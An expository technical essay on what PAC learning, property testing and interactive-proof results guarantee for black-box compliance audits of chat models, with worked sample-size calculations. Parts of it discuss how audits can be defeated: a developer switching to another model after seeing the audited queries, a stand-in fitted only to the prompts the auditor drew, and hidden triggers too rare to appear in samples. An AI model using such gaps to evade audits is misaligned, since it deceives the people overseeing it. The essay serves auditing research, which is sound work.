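# Where learning-theory guarantees fail for audits of chat models, and what can be repaired

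## What PAC and property-testing guarantees promise an auditor

An outside auditor who wants to know whether a chat model keeps to a rule can usually only send it prompts and read the answers. In such a black-box audit, the auditor can't see the model's weights or internal states, and since nobody can send every possible prompt, any conclusion about the model is an inference from a sample. Two branches of theoretical computer science deal with such inferences. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the study of how many examples it takes to reconstruct an unknown function well enough to predict its values. Property testing is the study of how many it takes to tell whether an unknown function has some property or is far from having it.

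PAC learning and property testing offer the same kind of guarantee. Given enough examples, the procedure reaches a conclusion with error at most ε, and it fails with probability at most δ. This is useful to an auditor because the number of examples needed is sometimes small and does not grow with the size of the system under study. But the theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that each has a correct yes-or-no label, and that the function stays the same throughout. Learning theorems also assume that the function belongs to a class the learner fixed beforehand. A chat model answers in free text, its rules are often vague, and its developer updates it frequently, so all of these assumptions are open to doubt, though the doubt affects some audit claims more than others.

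### Twenty flags in a thousand answers

Suppose a developer's specification, the published document that sets out how its model should behave, prohibits the assistant from arguing for one side of a contested political question. An auditor chooses an audit distribution, which is a random procedure for producing prompts, draws 1,000 prompts from it independently, and collects one answer to each. A judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether each answer complies and flags 20 as violations.

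*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the general form of such an audit. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pair of prompt and answer, which turns a compliance claim into a claim about an average. Here the average is the violation rate p, the probability that an answer breaks the rule when the prompt is drawn from a stated distribution. The model samples its answers at random, so each prompt has its own violation probability, and p is the mean of these over the audit distribution. A rate of 2% could mean that every prompt produces a violation one time in fifty, or that one prompt in fifty produces a violation every time. With one answer per prompt, the number of flags has the same distribution in both cases.

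The observed rate, p̂, is 2%. How far off could it be? A first answer comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For m independent draws,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points. The auditor can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 6.3%, but has no useful lower bound. The proof uses no facts about the model's inner workings. It uses independence at one step, where the expectation of a product of terms, one for each draw, splits into a product of expectations.

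That margin is wider than necessary here, because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover rates near one half, where counts vary most. The standard deviation of p̂ over 1,000 draws is 1.6 points when p is 50% and only 0.44 points when p is 2%. Clopper and Pearson's older method, published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives its two equations for language model outputs. Given k flags, the lower end of the interval is the rate at which k or more flags would occur with probability δ/2, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur with probability δ/2. For 20 flags in 1,000 draws, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

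The choice of method can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose the developer claims a violation rate of at most 5%. On the same 1,000 answers, the exact interval supports this claim, but Hoeffding's margin is too wide to support it. The exact interval would contradict a claim of at most 1%.

The usual normal approximation is unreliable at rates this close to 0, although its interval of 1.1% to 2.9% looks better still. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, explains that near 0 and 1, intervals from such approximations contain the true rate less often than the stated confidence level, whereas Clopper–Pearson intervals reach at least that level at every sample size. With no flags, the normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero.

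An auditor who finds zero flags can still bound the violation rate. If the true rate were ε, the chance that m independent draws all came back clean would be (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The auditor can rule out any ε for which that chance falls below δ. For δ = 0.05, the boundary is at εm = ln 20, or about 3, so the violation rate is at most about 3/m. A thousand clean answers bound it at 0.3%, and a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000. A two-sided interval is slightly wider because it reserves half of δ for a lower end that is already zero. Its upper limit, given in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) as 1 − 0.025^(1/m), is 0.37% for a thousand clean answers.

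All of this holds only if the draws are independent. An auditor short of prompts might take ten answers to each of 100 prompts and treat them as 1,000 independent draws. If each prompt either always or never draws a violation, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information. Two bad prompts would produce the same 20 flags, but the evidence would be only 2 violations in 100 draws, for which the exact interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. The labels matter just as much, because the interval bounds the rate at which this judge flags answers, which equals the violation rate only if the judge is right.

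### Certificates for language models

Claims of this form are now appearing for real systems. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing them. Each claim is a "probabilistic specification", a statement about a probability over a distribution of inputs (not a developer's specification). In the paper's example, the model responds safely with probability at least 0.99 on a distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. To check this, the program draws independent prompts, runs the model on each, passes the responses to an external judge and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number judged safe.

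A single observation can be a whole conversation. In one of their programs, the prompts come from a graph of harmful questions, with edges between questions of similar meaning. The program takes a random walk through three neighbouring questions, puts them to the model as one conversation, and records a success only if the judge finds all three responses safe. Each conversation counts as one draw because the conversations are independent of each other, even though the responses within a conversation are not.

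Chaudhary and colleagues turn the theorem's premises into two engineering requirements on outside tools. A tool must be stateless, so a language model acting as judge has to start a fresh session for every run. It must also be immutable, so its distribution of outputs for a given input never changes. They don't guarantee that the judge is accurate. They acknowledge that the certificates are sensitive to the judge's accuracy, and leave the development of better judges to other research.

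Their driving tests show what 200 draws can establish. They gave Qwen2-VL, a small open model that reads images, street scenes from a simulator and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The model was right 83.2% of the time in clear weather (95% interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% of the time in hard rain (95% interval 3% to 10%). No refinement of the statistics would change the conclusion that the model does much worse in hard rain. But that conclusion is about scenes from this simulator, and it applies to real streets only as far as the simulator resembles them.

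A second experiment shows how much a result can depend on which probability an interval bounds. Models had to keep private email addresses out of their answers when a random mixture of adversarial instructions preceded the request. With one sampled answer per prompt, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 0.94 to 0.99 for Qwen-3 (4B), another small open model. A verifier that bounds the probability over all the answers the model could give to a prompt produced bounds averaging 0.52 to 0.76 for the same model. These results are compatible because the first describes the model under its default way of choosing words, while the second describes its whole distribution of possible outputs. An auditor who reports "95% confidence" should also state which of these was the target, since that matters more than the confidence level.

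*Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) extends the same kind of certificate from safe answers to correct ones. Some of this work uses the term "PAC" loosely. Nazeri and colleagues use "PAC bounds" for the exact interval on one fixed prompt's violation probability, although their problem involves no learning and no class of functions. This is harmless as long as nobody assumes that the premises and sample sizes of PAC learning also apply. Certifying a violation rate means estimating it, which is the least demanding task an auditor might take on.

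### Testing for a property

Sometimes the auditor wants a decision rather than a number. *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) gave the general definition. A property is the set F of functions that have it. A function f is ε-far from F if every member of F disagrees with f with probability greater than ε on an input drawn from a distribution D. The tester receives ε, δ and independent examples (x, f(x)), with x drawn from D. For every f and every D, it must accept with probability at least 1 − δ if f is in F, and reject with probability at least 1 − δ if f is ε-far from F.

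In the political example, let f(x) be 1 if the answer to prompt x breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and assume for now that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Full compliance is then a set containing only the function that is 0 everywhere, and the distance from it equals the violation rate. The tester draws about 3/ε prompts, accepts if no answer is flagged, and rejects otherwise, which is the 3/m rule restated.

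The definition does not constrain the tester when f lacks the property but lies within ε of it. *XAudit* (2022) defines an auditor similarly, with parameters ε and δ, and leaves the same gap. When the audited score is above zero but no more than ε, no finite number of queries secures a guarantee on the decision. Most chat models probably fall in this gap. If a model breaks the rule once in a thousand answers and the auditor sends 1,000 prompts, the model will fail a test for full compliance about 63% of the time and pass by luck the rest of the time.

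A variant that Goldreich and colleagues list suits auditors better. The tester must pass whatever is closer than one distance and fail whatever is farther than a second, larger distance. An auditor might want to pass models with a violation rate of at most 1% and fail those at 3% or more. Six hundred prompts are enough for this, because passing models with ten or fewer flags keeps the chance of each kind of mistake below 5%. The auditor still promises nothing about models between 1% and 3%, but does get to choose those limits.

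Testing a function can take far fewer examples than learning it, and one case in the 1998 paper is close to an audit. The inputs are strings of n bits, and F contains every function that returns 1 whenever the first bit is 1, with no restriction on the other inputs. A tester samples only inputs whose first bit is 1 and checks whether the function returns 1 on them. It needs on the order of (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, whatever n is. A learner also has to find out what the function does on the unrestricted half, which takes a number of examples exponential in n. A rule about political questions has the same structure. It doesn't restrict how the model responds to requests for recipes, so the auditor doesn't need to learn how the model handles them.

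The same paper also has bad news. Some properties are about as hard to test as they could be: Goldreich and colleagues prove that there are sets F for which any tester must look at a constant fraction of all inputs, even with free choice of queries and unlimited computing time. Nor do tests combine as one might hope. A function can be close to having each of two properties and far from having both at once, so passing two tests does not amount to passing a test for the conjunction. Rules that apply answer by answer escape this trouble, because the auditor can count an answer as bad if it breaks any of them. Properties of the model's behaviour as a whole do not escape it so easily. (Property testing also reaches beyond yes-or-no functions, for instance to random strings too long to read in full, which Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024), in *Support Testing in the Huge Object Model*, study.)

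*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) describes how estimation reduces, in principle, to property testing. An auditor divides the range from 0 to 1 into bands of width ε and tests, for each band, whether the model's score lies in it. The paper reports no known testing result that would do this for the fairness measures it considers. It also distinguishes its task, estimating one quantity, from learning the model.

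### Learning a stand-in for the model

The most ambitious thing an auditor could do is build a function that predicts, for a new prompt, whether the model's answer would break the rule. This is a PAC learning problem. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) describes a learner with access to two routines. EXAMPLES returns random positive instances of an unknown concept, and ORACLE reports whether a given instance belongs to the concept. Valiant remarked that in a real system ORACLE might be a human expert or a database of past observations. In an audit, the judge serves as ORACLE.

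*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) states the definition in the form now used, with separate parameters for error (ε) and confidence (δ). The learner assumes that the target belongs to a hypothesis class C, which is a set of yes-or-no functions. C is learnable if some procedure and some sample size m(ε, δ) meet the following condition for every target c in C and every distribution D. Given m independent draws from D, each with its correct label c(x), the procedure has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a function h whose probability of disagreeing with c on a fresh draw from D is at most ε.

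Valiant uses an urn containing a great many marbles to illustrate why a learner has to assume a class. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample gives almost no information about the rest. If there are only S types, 200·(S + 4.6) draws are enough to see, with 99% probability, types that together make up all but 1% of the urn, however common or rare each type is. The sample size depends on S, which the learner has to know beforehand.

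For a finite class, the proof in Blumer and colleagues is short enough to show where each premise enters:

1. Take any function h in C with error greater than ε. The chance that one random example fails to expose it is less than 1 − ε. This step needs correct labels, and it needs the examples to come from the same distribution on which the learner measures error.
2. The chance that m examples all fail to expose it is at most (1 − ε)^m, hence at most e^(−εm). This step needs independence, and a target that has not changed along the way.
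3. The chance that any bad function in C survives is at most |C|·e^(−εm), where |C| is the number of functions in the class. This step needs a class fixed before the data arrive.
4. The target is in C, so at least one function fits all the examples, and the learner returns one that does. If m is at least (1/ε)·ln(|C|/δ), the chance that it is a bad one is at most δ.

Steps 1 and 2 repeat the 3/m rule. Learning requires more data because, in step 3, a single sample has to rule out every bad function at once.

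Counting functions is useless when the class is infinite, so the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is used instead. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because some interval contains both, either one, or neither of two given points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Linear rules on n numerical features have VC dimension n + 1, and the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension. The central theorem of Blumer and colleagues is that, apart from trivial cases and a mild technical condition, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. A sample of size max((4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε)) is enough. Every method needs at least d·(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)) examples, a number that grows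 without limit as d does.

The three tasks differ enormously in price. With ε and δ both at 0.05:

| Task | What the auditor gets | Class of functions assumed | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the violation rate | A rate, give or take 5 points | None | 738, by Hoeffding's inequality |
| Testing for full compliance | Accept or reject | None | 59 |
| Learning a stand-in | A function that predicts the judge's verdicts | One with finite VC dimension | About 1.3 million are enough for a linear rule on 1,000 features |

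The last figure is an upper bound, and the number actually needed may be much lower, since the corresponding lower bound is only about 800. However, an error of 0.05 is far too high for this purpose. In the political example, a stand-in that always predicts "compliant" is wrong only 2% of the time, so it meets the guarantee even though it is useless. To identify the prompts that cause violations, the auditor needs an ε well below the violation rate. At ε = 0.002, the same formula gives about 51 million labelled answers. PAC verification can reduce the auditor's work by shifting the learning to an untrusted party, so that the auditor only checks the result.

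Most compliance claims do not need a stand-in for the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) defines "PAC auditing" by keeping the PAC framework but replacing prediction error with a general property of the model. An auditor who wants one number from a fixed model therefore no longer needs to assume a hypothesis class, the premise that looks least plausible for a chat model. The auditor still needs independent draws from the right distribution, correct labels and a model that does not change.

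### When a premise fails

A failed premise is repairable if the auditor can still support the same claim by collecting more data or using a better estimator. For example, an auditor who takes ten answers to each of 100 prompts and counts them as 1,000 samples violates the premise that samples are independent. The auditor can repair this by counting prompts instead of answers and drawing more prompts.

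A failure is conditionally repairable if the auditor must either weaken the claim or get information that queries cannot provide. The interval from 1.2% to 3.1% applies to the audit distribution. The public presumably cares more about the deployment distribution, the prompts and conversations the model receives in real use, which querying the model cannot reveal. The auditor can limit the claim to their own prompts or ask the developer for usage data.

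An audit fails if no number of black-box queries can support its claim. For example, queries cannot show that the assistant never argues for one side, because m clean answers cannot rule out a violation rate of 3/m, which is above zero for any m. Other claims fail for a different reason. *XAudit* defines a property as testable only if any two models that agree on every input receive the same score. Whether the developer deliberately trained the assistant to favour one party is therefore not testable, because a model trained that way and a model that wasn't could give the same answer to every prompt.

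## When an audit needs a fixed class of possible models

An auditor who wants only the violation rate needs no hypothesis class, whatever the model's size. The auditor does need one to predict the model's behaviour on prompts that nobody sent, for example to claim that the assistant will also stay neutral on a referendum that none of the audit prompts mentioned.

### Two models that agree on every query

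We can treat the model as a function h that assigns 1 to a prompt if the answer breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that any such function is possible, and that the auditor sends a set S of prompts and records the verdicts. A second function h′, equal to h on S and to 1 − h everywhere else, is then also possible and would have produced the same audit. On each prompt outside S, one of the two models breaks the rule and the other complies, so any prediction the auditor makes there is wrong for one of them.

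Choosing later prompts based on earlier answers doesn't help. *Active Fairness Auditing* proves this by induction. A deterministic auditor picks the first prompt before seeing any answer, so it is the same for both models, and both give the same verdict on it. The second prompt depends only on that verdict, so it is also the same, and so on for every later prompt. The auditor therefore ends with the same record for both models and files the same report on each.

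The same construction seems to make estimation fail as well. If h never breaks the rule, h′ breaks it on everything outside S, and the two violation rates could be almost 100 percentage points apart. Random sampling still works because its guarantee is for a function that does not depend on the draw, whereas h′ depends on S. A model that breaks the rule almost everywhere will almost never yield a clean random sample. In one example in the paper, the group that matters has n inputs, and for any deterministic auditor with at most n/2 queries, some model makes the estimate wrong by at least 25 points. A random sampler gets within 25 points at least 90% of the time, with a number of queries that doesn't grow with n.

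This protection covers only the average. It doesn't reveal a hidden trigger too rare to appear in the sample, and it no longer holds if the developer can change the model after seeing which prompts the auditor drew.

### Counting the possible models

If the auditor can list the possible functions in advance, the proof for finite classes in the previous section gives a sample size. For a class H with |H| members,

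m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

independent prompts are enough to learn a stand-in with error at most ε.

Suppose that every prompt falls under one of 20 topics, and that on each topic the model either always breaks the rule or never does. The class then contains 2²⁰ functions, about a million. At ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives (13.9 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 340 prompts. The number of prompts grows with the logarithm of the class size, so going from a million functions to a trillion adds only about 280 more. The assumption about topics is the weak point, because a model that breaks the rule on some wordings of a question and not on others isn't in the class, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

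An auditor could avoid that risk by choosing a class that certainly contains the model. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10¹³, so by the formula, the auditor would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ prompts, which would take about 7,000 years at a thousand prompts a second.

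The formula gives a sufficient number of prompts, but the number needed may be far smaller, so the result does not prove that such a model cannot be audited. The formula counts each parameter setting separately, although many settings produce the same answers, and even more produce the same verdicts once a judge reduces each answer to yes or no. It also adds up the chances that each wrong function survives the sample, without accounting for the overlap between similar functions.

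More importantly, the formula gives the number of answers needed to learn a stand-in for the model, and most audits don't need a stand-in. The previous section described a class of functions on n bits that must return 1 whenever the first bit is 1 and are otherwise unrestricted. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, point out that its VC dimension is of order 2ⁿ. For n = 100 that is more than 10²⁹, yet 59 random examples are enough to test whether a function has the property at ε = δ = 0.05. So a developer can't cite the figure of 2 × 10¹⁴ as a reason to refuse an audit, even though an auditor can't collect that many answers.

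### What a known class buys

When the class is small and the auditor knows it, an audit can need far fewer queries. *Active Fairness Auditing* studies audits of demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive decision. If the model is a linear rule on d features, and the features follow a known Gaussian distribution in each group, an auditor who can choose the inputs needs about d queries, up to logarithmic factors. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, where ε is the margin of error. For 20 features and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the auditor needs some multiple of 20 queries instead of some multiple of a million. So few are enough because a linear rule has a flat boundary, and the points where it crosses each axis determine the rest of it.

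The advantage disappears as the class grows. The paper proves a lower bound on the auditor's budget for any class with VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and any ε up to 1/40. If an auditor's budget is below the order of min(d, 1/ε²), then for some distribution and some model in the class, its estimate is off by more than ε with probability above 1/8. Once d exceeds 1/ε², no auditor can guarantee much better results than random sampling. At ε = 1/40 this happens at a VC dimension of 1,600, which is tiny for a neural network.

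Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied the same effect under a stricter standard. In their setting, which they take from *Active Fairness Auditing*, the developer declares a hypothesis class and the auditor queries the model. The developer may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers on the audited inputs. The wider the range of parity gaps among the models still available, the less the audit guarantees. This range is at most 2, since each gap lies between −1 and 1.

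If the class contains every function, the range is exactly 2 minus the sum of the shares queried in each of the two groups. An auditor who queries 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8. The formula depends only on how many inputs the auditor queries from each group, so no strategy for choosing them beats choosing at random. An auditor who doesn't know the class is in the same position. Godinot and colleagues extend the claim to classes that can fit any labels on a limited number of inputs and still predict well on the rest, as large models often can. That extension is less secure because it rests on a lower bound for the range, and the bound doesn't show that random queries achieve it.

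Their experiments used three tables of data about people: StudentPerf (395 students, predicting who passes an exam), COMPAS (6,172 defendants, predicting reoffending) and AdultIncome (22,268 adults, predicting income). They sampled 500 settings across four model families (linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees) and treated each combination of family and settings as a hypothesis class. They measured a class's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. They audited a random 10% of each table and computed the range of parity gaps that remained possible.

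The range grew with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome it came close to 2 for the most expressive classes, which are therefore no easier to audit with well-chosen queries than with random ones. The effect was smaller on COMPAS, where no class had a capacity above 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. The classes that predicted best on COMPAS and AdultIncome had low capacity and left little room for manipulation, so an honest developer would probably pick one that is easy to audit. But switching to the most manipulable class in a family reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except for trees and linear models on StudentPerf.

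None of these models is a language model. An auditor could in principle query a whole table, but can't query every possible prompt. The queried share of all possible prompts is practically zero, so if the model could be any function, the audit leaves the full range open. The theorem therefore carries over to chat models better than the experiments do. The theorem doesn't affect an auditor who estimates the violation rate of one fixed model from random prompts.

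### Testing whether the model belongs to the class

Checking the class assumption before relying on it is a property-testing problem. Blais and colleagues show that for many common classes, testing requires almost as many examples as learning when the tester has only random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. Testing for linear rules on n features requires at least on the order of n/log n examples, while learning them takes on the order of n. For unions of k intervals and for decision trees of size k, the lower bound for testing is on the order of k/log k.

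VC dimension alone can't give such bounds, as the first-bit class shows. Blais and colleagues pair it with a "lower VC dimension", the largest k such that the class can label every set of k inputs in every possible way (ordinary VC dimension requires this of only one set). Suppose each input gets a random label. If the distribution covers fewer inputs than the lower VC dimension, some function in the class fits the labels, so the tester has to accept. If it covers many more inputs than the VC dimension, the labels are almost certainly far from every function in the class, so the tester has to reject. A correct tester must therefore tell whether a distribution covers few inputs or many, which is known to take many samples. When the two dimensions both equal d on a large enough set of inputs, the bound is on the order of d/log d samples.

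An auditor has an advantage over this tester because auditors can choose the distribution and send any prompt. If the tester knows the distribution, about √k examples are enough to test for unions of k intervals. For linear rules under a Gaussian distribution, a constant number of chosen queries is enough. But a real model will at best be close to some simple class, so a useful test has to accept models that are only close. For such tolerant tests, Blais and colleagues prove the same lower bound when the distribution is unknown, even if the tester can choose its queries.

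### A surrogate for the audited model

Another option is to assume a convenient class and see how well it works. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system named BAFA, which estimates a model's fairness gap. The gap here is the difference between two groups in how reliably the model ranks positive examples above negative ones. BAFA uses versions of BERT, a small, older language model, as surrogates for the audited model. After each round of queries, it trains two surrogates that match the audited model's scores on everything queried so far, one with the largest possible fairness gap and one with the smallest. These gaps form an interval for the true one, and BAFA next queries the texts on which the surrogates disagree most.

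BAFA needed far fewer queries than stratified random sampling to bring average error below 0.02. For a deliberately biased hate-speech classifier, tested on public comments from news sites in the CivilComments dataset, BAFA needed 144 queries and stratified sampling needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that was used to infer occupations from short biographies, the counts were 340 and 1,748. The ratios between these counts are rough because the baseline varied widely between runs (the 95% interval for the 5,956 figure is 1,268 to 7,652). At a looser error target of 0.05, the gap on GPT-4.1-mini narrowed to 148 queries against 212.

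How often the intervals contained the true gap depended heavily on how similar the surrogate was to the audited model. On the hate-speech classifier, itself a relative of BERT, they did so 95% to 99.9% of the time, depending on how BAFA chose its queries. On GPT-4.1-mini, they did so only 33% to 37% of the time. The misses were small, about 0.01 on average, but Hartmann and colleagues say that with a mismatched surrogate the interval is an operational proxy and not a coverage guarantee.

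This weakens the savings too. The researchers knew the true gap, so they could tell when the error had dropped below 0.02. A real auditor would have to rely on the interval, which was wrong about two times in three for GPT-4.1-mini. A surrogate seems useful for deciding which prompts to send, but an auditor who can't show that it resembles the model should base the final claim on a random sample.

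### Help from the provider

The auditor could also have the developer do the learning. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification, in which a verifier with little data exchanges messages with an untrusted prover who has more data or better access. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier obtains a good function if the prover is honest, and either rejects or still obtains a good function if the prover cheats, even with unlimited computing power. In an audit, the developer would be the prover, and the function would be a stand-in that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt.

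When some function in the class fits perfectly, the prover can send a candidate and the verifier can measure its error using on the order of 1/ε² random examples, whatever the VC dimension. For a linear stand-in on 1,000 features with an error of at most 0.002, the learning bound in the previous section came to about 51 million labelled answers, but if a developer supplies the stand-in, about 1,500 random prompts with no wrong predictions establish the same error bound with 95% confidence. This check needs no hypothesis class because it only estimates the error of one given function.

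Verification is harder when no function in the class fits well. A stand-in with an error of 15% might be the best available, or the developer might have sent a poor one on purpose. The verifier then needs evidence that every function in the class has a substantial error. Goldwasser and colleagues describe such evidence for threshold rules, which return 0 below some cut-off and 1 above it. The prover names two points a ≤ b and claims that a fraction ℓ of examples lie below a with label 1, and another fraction ℓ lie above b with label 0. A threshold that gets any example in the first group right must have its cut-off below a, so it gets the whole second group wrong. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least ℓ, and the verifier can check both fractions with a few random examples.

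Proofs of this kind exist for a few classes. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) later added more.

| Class | Distribution of inputs | Examples the verifier needs | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of t parity functions on n bits | Uniform | Polynomial in n, t and 1/ε | Goldwasser and colleagues |
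| d thresholds side by side | Any | About √d, for an error within ε of twice the best | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Functions of only k of the n bits | Uniform | On the order of 2ᵏ | Gur and colleagues |
| Constant-depth circuits with XOR gates | Uniform | Quasi-polynomial in n, for an error within a polylogarithmic factor of the best | Gur and colleagues |
| Unions of k intervals | Any | On the order of √k/ε² | Bun and colleagues |
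| Unions of k disjoint boxes in a fixed number of dimensions | Any | About k^(6/7), times a polynomial in 1/ε | Bun and colleagues |

Goldwasser and colleagues construct some classes for which a verifier needs as many examples as a learner would, up to a logarithmic factor. Bun and colleagues cite a general lower bound on the order of √d/ε² examples for verification under arbitrary distributions, where d is the VC dimension. For d equal to a trillion and ε = 0.05, the bound is in the hundreds of millions, up to a constant factor. Gur and colleagues give a protocol that needs only a constant number of labelled examples for every class of yes-or-no functions, but it lets the honest prover use unlimited computing power. They present it as a sign that this model of verification becomes trivial without a limit on that power.

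Nothing in the table comes close to the functions a large language model can compute on text, and the results for uniformly random bits have little bearing on prompts people write. For chat models, the usable part of PAC verification is the easy case, where the developer supplies a stand-in and the auditor measures its error. The developer has to cooperate and hand over the stand-in before the auditor draws the prompts. Otherwise, the developer could send one that is right only on those prompts.

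## From free-text answers to yes-or-no verdicts

The learning and testing theorems so far concern functions that return 0 or 1. A chat model returns text, which usually differs each time someone sends the same prompt. An auditor can work with the text directly, by trying to predict it or comparing it with other text, or can have a judge turn each answer into a yes-or-no verdict before doing any statistics. Keeping the text preserves more information, but nearly every guarantee then requires far more resources.

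### Predicting the text

If the auditor wants a stand-in that predicts the answer itself, not just whether it breaks the rule, the learner has as many labels as there are possible answers. VC dimension is defined for two labels, so it no longer applies.

Natarajan proposed a replacement for the VC dimension in the late 1980s. The Natarajan dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of prompts that can each be assigned two different answers so that, for every way of choosing one of the two per prompt, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. With two labels, this is the VC dimension. A finite Natarajan dimension is enough for learning when the number of labels is bounded. For three decades it was unclear whether it is enough in general, until Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, constructed a class with Natarajan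 dimension 1 that no procedure can learn. They also proved that a class is learnable if and only if its DS dimension, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had defined in 2014, is finite.

The DS dimension uses a weaker condition than a free choice between two answers at each prompt. It is defined using finite sets of answer patterns on d prompts, where each pattern lists one answer per prompt. A set qualifies if, for every pattern in it and every prompt, it also contains a pattern that differs from that one only at that prompt. The DS dimension is the largest d for which the class contains such a set. For example, suppose the first prompt has possible answers A, B and C, the second has D, E and F, and the class produces the six patterns AD, BD, BE, CE, CF and AF. Each pattern has a neighbour that changes only the first answer and one that changes only the second, so the DS dimension is 2. The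 Natarajan dimension is 1, because no two answers to the first prompt both occur with the same two answers to the second.

Such a set prevents learning because a learner who has seen the answers to all but one of the d prompts still faces at least two possibilities for the last, and any guess is right for only one of them. The learner is wrong at least half the time, averaged over the patterns and the choice of hidden prompt. If the class contains such sets for every d, more data doesn't help.

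The Natarajan dimension still matters for the amount of data. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, studied learners that have to come within ε of the best function in the class when no function fits perfectly. Their method first learns a short list of candidate answers for each prompt and then learns to choose from the list. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, tightened the cost of the first step, which brings the total, up to logarithmic factors, to

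DS/ε + (Nat + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is the number of examples needed to build the list, and the second is the number needed to choose from it. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) describes the same division, in which the DS dimension "controls whether a correct label is represented at all". With a DS dimension of 1,000 and a Natarajan dimension of 10, building the list takes more examples than choosing from it until ε falls below about 0.01.

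A chat model's answers have a maximum length, so the number of labels is finite and the Natarajan dimension is enough after all, but this doesn't help much. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and from which users often sample 250 tokens. That allows about 10¹²⁷⁷ different answers. In the bound that Cohen and colleagues use for limited lists of labels, the sample size grows with the Natarajan dimension times the logarithm of the number of labels, and that logarithm is about 2,900 here.

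All of this also assumes one correct label per prompt, but a model that samples its answers has many. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) let each prompt have up to ℓ correct answers. If each example shows just one correct answer, chosen by someone else, the number of examples needed can grow like 1/ε^ℓ. If the learner can instead propose an answer and be told whether it is correct, about 1/ε examples are enough for the same classes.

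Hanneke and colleagues give an example with three labels. Either label 1 is correct for every input, together with one of the other two, or labels 2 and 3 are correct for every input and label 1 never is. A learner can find out which case holds by proposing label 1 once and being told whether it is correct, but not by only watching correct answers from someone who never shows label 1. They also prove that when the number of correct answers is unlimited, as seems realistic for free text, no dimension determined by finite parts of the hypothesis class can characterize learnability.

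An auditor who collects a chat model's answers is like a learner who only observes. Asking a judge for yes-or-no verdicts gives the auditor more useful feedback.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Many audit questions require a comparison rather than a prediction. An auditor may ask whether the model on sale is the one the developer submitted for testing, or whether the assistant answers supporters of two rival parties in the same way. In the strictest version, the auditor must decide whether two distributions over strings are equal or differ by more than ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

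Estimating the total variation distance between two models' free-text answers can take more samples than an auditor could collect. Suppose one model picks uniformly from N possible strings, and another picks uniformly from a fixed half of them, chosen at random. Their total variation distance is one half, but the auditor can't tell them apart until some string repeats, because until then either model's output is a list of different strings with no pattern. Repeats only become likely after about √N draws. For n-bit strings, Bun and colleagues give the number of samples as on the order of 2^(n/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. For 10¹²⁷⁷ possible answers, it would be around 10⁶³⁸. Gao and colleagues expect real text to be easier, because a language model gives substantial probability to only a few tokens at each position. How much easier depends on how concentrated the model's answers are,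 which the auditor would have to assume.

A weaker claim has to replace equality in total variation, and there are several to choose from.

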